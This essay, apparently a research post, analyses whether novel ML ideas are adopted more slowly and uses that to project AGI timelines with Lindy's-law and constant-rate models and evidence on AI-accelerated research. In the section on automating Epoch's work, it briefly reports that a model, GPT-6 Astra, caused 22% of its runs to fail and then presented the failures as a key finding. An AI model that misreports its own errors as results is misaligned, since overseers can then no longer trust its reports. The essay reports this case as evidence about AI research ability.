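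The transformer was a deep idea with no missing inputs, and it spread quickly. Muon had high missing inputs but only medium novelty, and it was adopted in nine months. The three techniques with both high novelty and high missing inputs took 29, 48 and 57 months. The seven with neither had a median lag of nine months. In this sample, neither high novelty nor high missing inputs alone went with a long delay, though there is only one case of each.

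That reading depends largely on the disputed claim that human feedback and trained reasoning had to wait for better base models. If they didn't, both belong with the transformer as novel ideas that already had everything they needed. The lags in that group would then be 12, 29 and 57 months, which fits the depth explanation much better.

### Recoding the disputed cases

Coders could reasonably rate the novelty of several advances differently. The transformer, human feedback and mixture-of-experts would drop to medium if coders counted their forerunners, from 2016, 2012 and 1991 respectively, as precedents. Muon would rise to high if coders discounted earlier optimizers that treated a whole matrix at once, such as Shampoo from 2018.

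| Change to the first coding | ρ for novelty and lag | p for ρ | p from Fisher's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.68 | 0.015 | 0.55 |
| Transformer medium | 0.74 | 0.006 | 0.18 |
| Human feedback medium | 0.56 | 0.06 | 1.00 |
| Human feedback and mixture-of-experts medium | 0.47 | 0.12 | 1.00 |
| The same, with Muon high | 0.37 | 0.24 | 1.00 |
| Later first uses for mixture-of-experts and Chinchilla | 0.62 | 0.03 | 0.55 |

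The last row uses the original novelty codes but counts Mixtral as the first leading mixture-of-experts model, which gives a lag of 83 months. It also counts LLaMA as the first adopter of Chinchilla scaling, with a lag of 11 months, because DeepMind published the scaling law and its own model together.

The correlation stays positive under all of these changes, but it weakens. Changing the entry for human feedback alone raises p above 0.05.

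The correlation depends more on how the ideas are dated than on any of these codes. Measuring the lags of the five components from their parent ideas, while leaving the other seven unchanged, lowers the correlation to about 0.1. That comparison is unfair because it lengthens only the lags of minor techniques, but it shows that dating ideas inconsistently can remove nearly the whole effect.

### When the label depends on the outcome

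*Label contamination* happens when the outcome a study is trying to explain influences the labels used to explain it. *The geography of novel and atypical research* (2025) distinguishes novelty, which is fixed when a paper is produced, from impact, which is recognition that comes afterward. A conceptual insight has elements of both, but a fair test of delayed adoption can use only its novelty.

Knowing an idea's history can bias a coder's depth label in two ways. First, a coder may call an idea deep because it succeeded. If the transformer had failed, the 2014 attention paper might now look like a useful trick for long sentences. This bias makes all successful ideas look deeper, whether they were adopted quickly or slowly. Second, a coder may call an idea deep because it was adopted slowly. This is more damaging to the test because it raises the labels of slow ideas in particular. For example,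 a coder who remembers that human feedback took nearly five years to reach a leading model may label it "high" rather than "medium", and that one change raises the correlation from 0.56 to 0.68.

Hiding the dates won't help much with techniques this famous, but a study could measure how much coders already know by asking them afterward to guess each technique's lag. If their guesses are accurate, the coding was not blind. The study could also include techniques whose outcomes are not well known, such as the 19 modifications that Zhao and colleagues tested. If coders rate obscure techniques as less novel than famous ones with similar descriptions, success is affecting their labels.

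### Measuring agreement between coders

A second coder shows how far the labels depend on one person's judgment. Two people will agree on some labels by luck, so researchers often use Cohen's kappa, which removes the agreement expected from chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose a second coder agrees with the first table except that they rate the transformer and human feedback medium and Muon high.

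| | Second coder: low | Second coder: medium | Second coder: high |
|---|---|---|---|
| First coder: low | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| First coder: medium | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| First coder: high | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The two coders agree on 4 + 3 + 2 = 9 of the 12 techniques, or 0.75. The first coder used each label four times, and the second used "low" four times, "medium" five times and "high" three times. Chance agreement is therefore (4 × 4 + 4 × 5 + 4 × 3) / 12² = 48/144, or 0.33, and κ = (0.75 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33) = 0.63.

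The first coder's labels give a correlation of 0.68 with lag (p = 0.015), while the second coder's give 0.52 (p of about 0.09). In a sample this small, two coders' labels can lead to different conclusions even when their kappa is between 0.61 and 0.80, a range commonly described as "substantial" agreement.

High agreement between coders doesn't prove that their labels are accurate. Two coders who have read the same histories will share the same hindsight bias, which will raise kappa but make the labels less accurate.

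### The effect of the publication date

Publication date predicts lag at least as well as novelty does. The rank correlation between date and lag in the twelve techniques is −0.72, so later techniques had shorter lags. Later techniques also tend to be less novel, with a correlation of −0.50 between date and novelty. Some of the apparent effect of novelty could therefore be an effect of date. A partial correlation estimates what is left after allowing for date:

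(0.68 − 0.72 × 0.50) / √((1 − 0.72²) × (1 − 0.50²)) = 0.53

After the correction, novelty still correlates moderately with lag, but p rises to about 0.09. The correction doesn't show whether developers really began adopting techniques faster or whether recent techniques only look fast because the table leaves out those that haven't been adopted yet.

A related study, *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science* (Trišović, 2026), found that a language model's release year predicted how soon its use in science peaked and how long that use lasted. The model's architecture, openness and size added little to the prediction once release year was accounted for. The study followed 62 models through more than 108,000 scientific papers that cited them, and separated papers that used a model from those that only mentioned it. Use of a typical model rose, peaked and then fell. Each later year of release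 was associated with a 27% shorter time to the peak and a 23% shorter lifespan (the time that use stayed above half its peak). Models from 2019 peaked after about four years, and those from 2022 after two.

If techniques behave in the same way, a comparison of a 2017 insight with a 2024 increment mostly compares 2017 with 2024. But this is only an analogy, for several reasons:

- The adopters are scientists choosing a finished model. Switching may take an afternoon, while a developer who adopts a new network design usually has to train a new model.
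- Time to peak use is different from time to first use. A model can peak early because its successor arrives early, even if nobody picked it up any faster.
- Models replace one another, but techniques accumulate. RMSNorm did not fall out of use when grouped-query attention appeared.
- "Architecture" here means whether a model has an encoder, a decoder or both, which says nothing about how deep an idea was.

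The annual reduction in time to peak may also be smaller than the reported 27%. Trišović had to leave out models whose use was still rising, and the reduction fell to 18% when the sample included only models with at least four years of data. A clear reduction remained, so the exclusion probably doesn't explain the whole trend.

*When Technology Outruns Science* (2026) found the opposite trend using another measure of scientific use. It examined 1,845 published comparisons of language models and found that the median age of the models tested rose from 246 days in 2023 to 531 in 2026. Part of this rise was inevitable, because few modern chatbots were old enough in 2023 to be a year out of date. The two studies can both be right, since scientists can adopt new models faster while journals keep publishing results about old ones. But someone could argue that science is either speeding up or slowing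 down by choosing one measure over the other.

### Published tests in other fields

No published study appears to have run this test on machine learning techniques. *Innovation adoption (2021)* comes close, using citations to trace the spread of algorithms such as LDA, a method of finding topics in text. Their adoption followed the usual S-shaped curve, slow at first, then fast, then level. Testing whether deeper ideas spread more slowly would also require a measure of each algorithm's novelty.

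The closest match is a study of European patents. *How Fast Is This Novel Technology Going to Be a Hit?* (Veugelers, Pezzoni and Visentin, discussion paper 2019, final version 2022) defines a new technology as the first patent to combine two particular technology classes. It identifies 10,782 that led to at least 20 further patents within 20 years, and measures how long each took to reach 10% of its estimated eventual total, which was 5.9 years on average. Combinations of similar classes reached that point 14.4 months sooner than combinations of dissimilar ones, but eventually led to fewer patents.

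This is good evidence for the depth explanation, but similar combinations were faster only when the researchers controlled for the broad field of technology. The effect therefore holds between inventions in comparable fields. The twelve techniques mix network design, chip software and post-training, so comparing them without a similar control could mislead in either direction.

In biomedical research, by contrast, patents cited novel papers sooner. *Technological impact of biomedical research* (Ke, 2020) examined papers from 1980 to 1999 that patents later cited, and measured novelty by how many of a paper's pairs of subject terms had never appeared together before. Highly novel papers received their first patent citation after 9.4 years on average, compared with 10.1 years for papers with no new pair. After controls for field, year and other features, the gap was about half a year. Ke suggests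 that novel papers cover less crowded topics and so face less competition for attention.

The studies may disagree because they timed different things. A first patent citation resembles first use, since it takes only one interested inventor. Reaching 10% of all eventual follow-up patents is closer to the start of wider use. Novel ideas might attract an early user quickly but still take longer to spread. If so, machine learning studies that measure only first use could miss a delay in becoming standard. Both studies also leave out ideas that nobody took up, although the patent study's results were similar after a statistical correction for this.

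### What a larger study would need

The number of cases depends on the size of the effect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation ρ at the 0.05 threshold, a study needs roughly

n = (2.8 / arctanh ρ)² + 3

techniques. That is 29 for a correlation of 0.5 and 85 for one of 0.3. Even combined, the lists by Barnett and by Cottier and colleagues, with 54 distinct techniques since 2017, are too short to find a modest effect.

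The study would also need censored cases, which a rank correlation can't handle. A Cox regression can. It models the chance that a developer adopts a technique in the next month, given that none has done so yet:

h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(b₁ × novelty + b₂ × missing inputs + b₃ × publication year)

h₀(t) is the monthly chance of adoption for a technique that scores zero on every criterion, and each b is the effect of one criterion with the others held constant. If exp(b₁) were 0.5, each step up in novelty would halve the monthly chance of adoption. A common rule of thumb is to have at least ten adoptions per criterion, so this model needs at least 30, plus the techniques not yet adopted. Adding the field of technology, as the patent study suggests, would require more adoptions.

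Researchers would have to set any cutoff between fast and slow adoption before they looked at the lags, as with the coding rules. To date when a technique became standard, they could build on tables such as those in *Numerical stability analysis of large language models* (2025), which record the normalization, activation function and type of attention in successive models. The best source for first use would be the developers, who know when they first tried each technique, when they put it into a training run, and which techniques they tested and dropped.

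## Projecting delays for ideas AGI may still need

If AGI needs an idea that current systems lack, that idea will take effect only after somebody discovers it, somebody shows that it works in a large model, and developers integrate it into their training and serving software.

total delay = discovery + demonstration at scale + integration

Adoption lags are measured from publication, so they can help estimate only how long an idea will take to be demonstrated and integrated. The transformer took a year to reach a leading model, trained reasoning took 29 months, and human feedback took nearly five years. One to five years after publication is therefore a reasonable range for another idea of this kind, and the link between novelty and lag among the twelve techniques is too fragile to narrow it. The lags can't be used to predict when an idea will be published, because the sample includes only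 techniques that somebody has already found.

Discovery could also be over already. STaR's training method was in print for two and a half years before o1, and the missing idea may be in one of the thousands of papers on new designs published since 2023. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Scott Alexander expects that if scaling stops working, there will be a few months of confusion while labs try out proposals they already have. In that case, only demonstration and integration would remain.

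### What people think is missing

Three abilities come up again and again in arguments that current methods fall short: continual learning, learning from few examples, and world models.

Continual learning means learning on the job. A language model's weights normally stay fixed once training ends, so what it learns during a task is lost unless it is saved in notes or used in a later training run. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has argued for a year and a half that this makes models less useful as workers. Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, pointed out that labs were training models in one skill after another, such as using a web browser or building financial models in Excel. That effort would make little sense if labs were close to building a human-like learner, which could pick up those skills by itself. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*,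 still held in late November that models lack basic learning capabilities.

Critics also complain that models need too many examples. DeepSeek-V3 trained on nearly 15 trillion words and word fragments, while a child hears perhaps 100 million words by the early teens. Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder of OpenAI who now runs his own company, told the Dwarkesh Podcast in November 2025 that models "generalize dramatically worse than people" and called this very fundamental. A year later, in a debate published on 27 November as *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo still listed data inefficiency among the limitations of current systems, though he expects it to "melt away relatively quickly" once AI speeds up research.

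A world model predicts how an AI system's surroundings will change, including how they will respond to the system's own actions. Yann LeCun, who won a Turing Award for his work on neural networks, is the best-known advocate of building AI systems around one. According to Alexander, LeCun thinks that the first AGIs may use deep learning but won't be language models. One such research system, Meta's V-JEPA 2 from June 2025, learned from over a million hours of video and about 62 hours of robot recordings, and could plan simple movements such as picking up an object and putting it down. Researchers disagree about whether language models need a separate world model, since some think that they already learn one from text and images. Robots still lack everyday physical skill. Ege Erdil, a Google DeepMind researcher who debated Kokotajlo, predicts that AI will control robots well enough to fold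 laundry at roughly human speed by the end of 2027.

These are names of abilities, and nobody knows which technique will supply them. A coder therefore can't rate the missing ideas for novelty, but can roughly guess what adopting them would require. Continual learning looks hard to integrate. A company now serves many users from one set of weights, and a model that learned from each user would need separate weights, or at least separate adjustments, for each one. A better way to learn from few examples might change only the training procedure, which would make it much easier to adopt.

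The number of missing ideas is just as uncertain. A system that learned from few examples might also learn on the job, so one idea could supply both abilities. Or many small improvements could supply all three abilities, with no new insight needed.

### Alexander's calculation

Alexander accepts, for the sake of argument, that language models will never become AGI, and asks how long a new paradigm would take to arrive. He arranges past discoveries like an evolutionary tree. The earlier AGI branches off from today's models, the bigger the new idea has to be. If the field went wrong with language models, AGI would need an idea as big as the transformer, which is nine years old. If the field went wrong earlier, AGI may need one as big as modern deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010.

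To turn these ages into forecasts he uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something that has lasted for a certain time will probably last about as long again. Here the thing that has lasted is the absence of a successor. His figures match this formula:

P(T > t) = a / (a + t)

The chance that the next big idea is more than t years away is a/(a + t), where a is the number of years since the last idea of the same size. This follows from assuming that the present is equally likely to fall at any point in the gap between the two ideas. If T is the remaining wait, the share of the gap that has already passed is a/(a + T), and under this assumption it is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The wait exceeds t years exactly when that share is less than a/(a + t), which happens with probability a/(a + t).

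With a = 9, the chance of waiting more than three years is 9/12, or 75%, which leaves a 25% chance that the idea arrives within three years. Alexander compares this estimate with the forecasts of people who expect language models to be enough for AGI, and concludes that the need for a new paradigm is no reason to assume AGI is indefinitely far away.

The same formula gives a 9/36, or 25%, chance of waiting more than 27 years. Anyone who accepts its 25% chance of a new transformer-sized idea by 2029 must also accept a 25% chance that none comes before 2053. The average wait is infinite, because the chance of a long wait falls too slowly as the wait grows. Alexander's main point still holds, since a 25% chance of AGI within a few years is enough to take seriously. But the calculation doesn't show that the idea will probably come soon.

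The result also depends heavily on which past discovery sets the size. Alexander's own list of landmarks gives these waits:

| Last idea of the same size | Age in 2026 | 25% chance within | 50% chance within | 75% chance within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained reasoning, 2024 | 2 years | 8 months | 2 years | 6 years |
| Transformer, 2017 | 9 years | 3 years | 9 years | 27 years |
| Modern deep learning, 2010 | 16 years | 5 years | 16 years | 48 years |
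| Multilayer perceptron, 1967 | 59 years | 20 years | 59 years | 177 years |

The multilayer perceptron is an early neural network with several layers. The list also dates ideas inconsistently, since it dates the transformer from its paper but human feedback and trained reasoning from the first systems that made them famous. Dating trained reasoning from STaR would double its age and every wait in the top row.

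Alexander thinks Lindy's law overestimates the wait, so he treats it as an upper bound. Later discoveries may be harder to make, but growing fields also attract more researchers. He thinks these effects usually cancel out, so big advances come at a fairly constant rate. In AI, however, the number of researchers has grown unusually fast, and AI can now contribute to the research.

He also expects little delay after discovery, because he thinks most of the five years from the transformer to ChatGPT went into scaling up. The dates support this only narrowly. GPT-3, already a very large model, came three years after the transformer paper. ChatGPT took another two and a half years, although training on human feedback needed little extra compute. So even if the first three years all went into scaling, nearly half of the wait had other causes. A lab with enormous computing resources could still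 spend a year or two learning how to make a new paradigm useful.

### A constant rate of discovery

Under Lindy's law, the chance of a discovery in any given year falls as the wait goes on. If nine more years pass without a transformer-sized idea, the median remaining wait rises from 9 years to 18. An alternative is to assume that ideas arrive at random but at a constant average rate, so that a long wait is no reason to expect a longer one. At one idea every nine years, the chances within t years are:

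P(at least one) = 1 − e^(−t/9)

P(at least two) = 1 − e^(−t/9) × (1 + t/9)

For five years, t/9 is 0.56 and e^(−0.56) is about 0.57, so the chance of at least one idea is 43%. The chance of at least two is 11%. Lindy's law gives 36% for at least one idea over the same period, so the choice of formula makes little difference in the short run. The difference is larger after 27 years, when the constant rate gives a 95% chance of at least one idea and Lindy's law gives 75%.

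At this rate, the median wait is about 6 years if AGI needs one more idea and 15 if it needs two. That difference matters far more than the choice between the formulas, and people who dispute what is missing disagree by at least one idea.

The nine-year figure is only a guess. By Alexander's accounting, nine years have passed since the transformer without another idea of its size, but that gap hasn't ended, so it is a poor estimate of the average gap. Counting from 2010 gives one such idea in 16 years, which would lower the chance of finding one idea within five years to 27%, and of finding two to 4%. If human feedback and trained reasoning were equally big ideas, there have been three in 16 years, and the chances rise to 61% and 24%. The estimated discovery rate therefore depends on the old dispute over which techniques count as insights.

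The rate may also reflect how hard people were looking for new ideas. According to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), Sutskever calls 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, and expects another age of research from 2026. If labs found few big ideas after 2020 because enlarging existing models brought larger gains, a renewed search could find them faster than the recent rate.

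On the other hand, both formulas count any sufficiently big idea as one that AGI needs. The next idea as important as the transformer might make models much cheaper to run without helping them learn on the job. If only half of ideas that big would supply what AGI needs, the chance of getting a suitable one within five years falls from 43% to 24%.

### Adding the time after discovery

An idea discovered in the fourth year of a five-year forecast won't affect that forecast unless developers adopt it within a year. The formula can account for this delay if we first subtract the time for demonstration and integration from the forecast period. The table does this for lags of one year, about what the transformer needed, and three years, close to the 33 months that trained reasoning needed for its demonstration and first copy. It assumes one idea every nine years and, for Lindy's law, an age of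 nine years.

| Forecast period | Lag after discovery | One idea, Lindy's law | One idea, constant rate | Two ideas, constant rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | none | 36% | 43% | 11% |
| 5 years | 1 year | 31% | 36% | 7% |
| 5 years | 3 years | 18% | 20% | 2% |
| 10 years | none | 53% | 67% | 31% |
| 10 years | 1 year | 50% | 63% | 26% |
| 10 years | 3 years | 44% | 54% | 18% |

A three-year lag more than halves the chance that one idea will be in use within five years, but lowers the chance within ten years only from 67% to 54%. Whether deep ideas are slow to adopt therefore matters a lot for a forecast of AGI by 2031 but fairly little for one by 2050. Uncertainty about discovery affects the longer forecast much more than whether the lag is one year or three.

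These figures assume that the missing idea has yet to be discovered. If it is already in print, only the lag before adoption remains, and a three-year lag would put the idea in use well within five years. A forecaster who sees a 30% chance that the idea is already in print would therefore estimate a 0.3 × 100% + 0.7 × 20% = 44% chance that it is in use within five years, instead of the table's 20%. The 30% is only illustrative, but the estimate depends heavily on whether the idea is undiscovered or merely neglected.

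### Counting insights since 1945

The Median Group, a small research organization, built the insight-counting model that gives a median date beyond the year 3000. The group defines insights as fundamental advances in understanding that let a system do more with the same resources. It separates them from growth in computing power because it assumes that more of it alone, however well people allocate it, won't be enough.

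A simplified version shows where such a late date comes from. Let f be the fraction of the necessary insights that people have already found. If they have found insights at a steady rate since 1945, it took 81 years to find the fraction f, and the rest will take

remaining wait = 81 × (1 − f) / f

years. If people have found 90% of the insights, the wait is 9 years. At 50% it is 81 years, and at 10% it is 729. A median beyond the year 3000 requires at least an even chance that people have found less than about 8% of what AGI needs.

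If every value of f is equally likely, the simplified model gives P(T > t) = 81/(81 + t), which is Alexander's formula with 81 years in place of 9. Under this formula, the chance of having all the insights is 5% by 2030 and 48% by 2100. The Median Group's own figures are 4% and 15%, which is close for 2030 but much lower for 2100.

The two forecasts therefore look like opposites but share most of their mathematics. Alexander counts from 2017 because he assumes that nothing before the transformer needs replacing and that one more idea will be enough. The Median Group counts from 1945 and allows for a great many more ideas. Neither assumption comes from data on discovery, and the list of past insights can't show which is right because it doesn't show how many insights AGI requires.

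### How compute affects discovery

The Median Group treats insights and computing power as separate, which is hard to maintain if an idea's value depends on compute, as the transformer's did. Forethought contrasts two pictures of discovery. In one, researchers draw ideas from a fixed pool, and more compute only lets them run more experiments. In the other, each increase in compute opens a new pool of ideas that would have been useless or invisible at smaller scales.

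Past rates of progress have different implications under these two views. Forethought cites estimates from Gundlach and colleagues that algorithms became 21,400 times as efficient between 2017 and 2025 at the compute levels developers used, but only 155 times as efficient at a fixed 10^18 FLOP. By these estimates, efficiency doubled about every 7 months as compute grew, and would have doubled about every 13 months if compute had stayed fixed.

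Any calculation based on one idea every nine years is less reliable because developers increased their training compute enormously during those nine years. A forecaster could conclude that discovery will slow if compute growth slows. But Forethought also points out that the next pool of ideas may be much richer or poorer than earlier ones, which would make the historical rate a weak guide in either direction.

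In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Steven Byrnes instead expects a new paradigm that would replace language models, need very little compute to reach AGI if implemented efficiently, and not rely on training data for its abilities. Researchers could then test new versions much faster than they can test language models. Byrnes also thinks that within a paradigm, people in machine learning quickly get close to the best efficiency their data and hardware allow. He sees the modest gains in core learning methods since the transformer as support for this, though he doesn't consider the analogy very strong evidence.

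If Byrnes is right, demonstration and integration could take months, because a small team could build the system and improve it without waiting for a giant training run. His view gives less reason to expect quick discovery. Researchers have had enough compute for years to test an idea that needs little of it, so a shortage of chips can't explain why nobody has found it. Either people have hardly looked or the idea is hard to find. More compute would allow more experiments, but it wouldn't make such an idea more obvious the way it would have made the transformer more obvious.

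The long integration lags of mixture-of-experts and human feedback are the wrong precedent for Byrnes's scenario, because those systems needed large models, distributed software, or people to write and compare answers. A paradigm that needs none of these could take a long time to discover and then be integrated with almost no delay.

### Longer forecasts

Some forecasters expect a longer wait even after the progress of 2026. Erdil's median for full automation is 2040, and he gives about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo puts that chance above 50%. In the debate that Patel hosted, Erdil says their main disagreement is whether better AI could keep improving AI research with a fixed supply of chips and roughly fixed data. Each generation of AI would use the same resources more efficiently, and the gains would continue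 over many orders of magnitude before running out. Erdil thinks the evidence is too thin to put much confidence in that scenario.

Kokotajlo expects automated research to find whatever is missing, so he doesn't need to know what it is. Erdil expects progress to keep depending on inputs that AI researchers can't simply think up, such as more chips and data. In terms of the three-part delay, Erdil's view implies that an idea might come early and still have to wait for its complementary inputs.

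Erdil's forecast has changed a lot, although his earlier and later forecasts concern slightly different events. According to *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*, he earlier expected AI to take 30 to 35 years or more to drive substantial economic growth, partly because he saw the ability to act as an agent as much harder than specialized intelligence. Andrej Karpathy, another former OpenAI researcher, told the Dwarkesh Podcast in October 2025 that AGI was still a decade away and described the remaining problems as tractable but difficult.

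Erdil's median of 2040 is close to the 15-year median wait for two transformer-sized ideas, if one arrives every nine years on average. The match is a coincidence, because Erdil doesn't count ideas, but it illustrates how a forecaster can arrive at a date well beyond the next few years without thinking that AGI needs the dozens of insights the Median Group's model allows for.

### Whether AI makes progress faster

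AI could shorten any of the three parts, and the evidence is strongest for engineering. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR gave people eight hours of working time to speed up a script for fine-tuning a model, and randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Making a script run faster is close to the definition of an engineering increment. Integration consists of the same kind of work, so results like this are a reason to expect shorter integration lags.

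METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides evidence about a whole company. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR's central estimate is that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. The speedup estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on the benchmark analysis, and falls to 1.4 when models from other labs are included. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can check only part of the reasoning.

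Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes AI's share of that acceleration. He models software progress as proportional to labor^0.55 × compute^0.45, where labor includes work by AI and compute is the amount the company uses for experiments. With compute fixed, doubling progress takes about 3.5 times as much labor. If the company also doubles its experimental compute, twice the labor is enough. A company whose researchers become faster has reason to buy them more compute, and after allowing for this, Tadepalli puts AI's share below half.

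The same reasoning suggests that AI has to speed up researchers much more than it speeds up progress. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, estimates that doubling overall progress implies a four- to ninefold increase in effective labor. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), she raises this to perhaps tenfold, because a faster pace uses up the easy ideas sooner. Yet Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that METR saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would stop the acceleration.

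If AI also doubled the rate at which people find transformer-sized ideas, to one every four and a half years, the chance of finding one within five years would rise from 43% to 67%, and the chance of finding two would rise from 11% to 31%. But METR's doubling refers to an index of benchmark scores, and better data, cheaper training and hundreds of small improvements could produce all of it without any conceptual insight. Showing that AI would shorten the wait for new ideas requires separate evidence that it can find them.

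### Whether AI can find new ideas

The best evidence that AI can produce new ideas, and not only search through known methods, comes from mathematics. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimization problems, no efficient algorithm can improve even slightly on the standard approximations unless P equals NP. Scott Aaronson reports in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction.

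But people posed the conjecture and decided it was worth proving. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who sees very little evidence that AI can "ask powerful questions" or open up profound new fields. Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours without that ability, and that machine learning needs it less than mathematics does. Mathematicians want to understand, so a new concept can be worth more to them than a list of settled conjectures. AI labs mostly want to know whether a recipe produces a better model, and deep learning has advanced for fifteen years with little new theory.

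Patel also draws on the history of the transformer. Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, argues in an unfinished essay that people could have invented it two years earlier because the main ingredients were already available. If big ideas in machine learning are usually overlooked combinations, a system that has read everything and never tires should be good at finding them. Hindsight weakens this argument, because the people making it already know which combination worked. In 2015, researchers would have had to find it among a great many possible combinations.

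Tests of AI on research work are less encouraging. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) graded models on tasks from Epoch AI's work by the standards Epoch applies to its staff. The models could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into usable experiments. In one pilot, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer, then presented the failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) repeated the exercise in November with newer models. None of the six models met the standard on any task, and in research tasks they reused existing ideas and relied on their first attempts.

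Epoch AI's work is mostly analysis and forecasting, and its standard is that a manager would accept the result without changes. A system could fail that test almost every time and still produce one excellent idea in a thousand, which is enough if a cheap experiment can identify it. The proofs came from a setting with that advantage, since a program can reject bad ones with very little computation.

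Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried something similar with network designs in *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution*. Their system, ASI-Arch, proposed changes to DeltaNet, a linear-attention design, wrote the code, trained the model, analyzed the result and used what it learned in the next attempt. It ran 1,773 experiments on models with 20 million weights. The team then tested about 150 of the best designs with 340 million weights, and 105 outperformed the existing designs in the comparison. With 1.3 billion weights, the best new design beat DeltaNet by an average of 0.97 percentage points, while Mamba2, a strong human design, beat it by 0.34.

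A language model then classified where each design's ideas had come from:

| Source of ideas | Top 105 designs | All designs |
|---|---|---|
| Published human research | 48.6% | 51.7% |
| The system's own earlier experiments | 44.8% | 38.2% |
| Original to the system | 6.6% | 10.1% |

Original ideas were rarer among the best designs than among the rest, and the best designs mostly combined proven components such as gates and convolutions. Most of these designs are increments by the definitions used here. As with the transformer, though, a new arrangement of old components could still be an insight, and we can't tell whether it is by classifying ideas by origin.

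The search also had little chance of finding a revolution. It started from one design and compared every candidate with it. It first tested candidates on tiny models, where an idea that helps only at scale would look useless. It stopped any run that trained at less than half the baseline's speed, which would exclude most ideas that need new kernels. It also automatically discarded any design whose loss was more than 10% below the baseline's, assuming that an error had leaked the answers to the model. That precaution is sensible, but it would also have discarded a real breakthrough of that size. The language models that proposed the designs, o3 and GPT-4.1, date from 2025 and are far weaker than those behind the proofs of 2026.

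How much AI shortens discovery may therefore depend on how easily a lab can test a candidate idea. Of the three missing abilities, learning from few examples is the easiest to test. A lab can fix the amount of training text, let an AI system try thousands of methods, and measure which one predicts unseen text best. Continual learning is harder to test, because an experiment has to follow a model through weeks of varied work, and a model that keeps good notes could pass without having learned much. Tests of world models can run quickly in simulation, but success there doesn't guarantee that a robot will work in a real kitchen.
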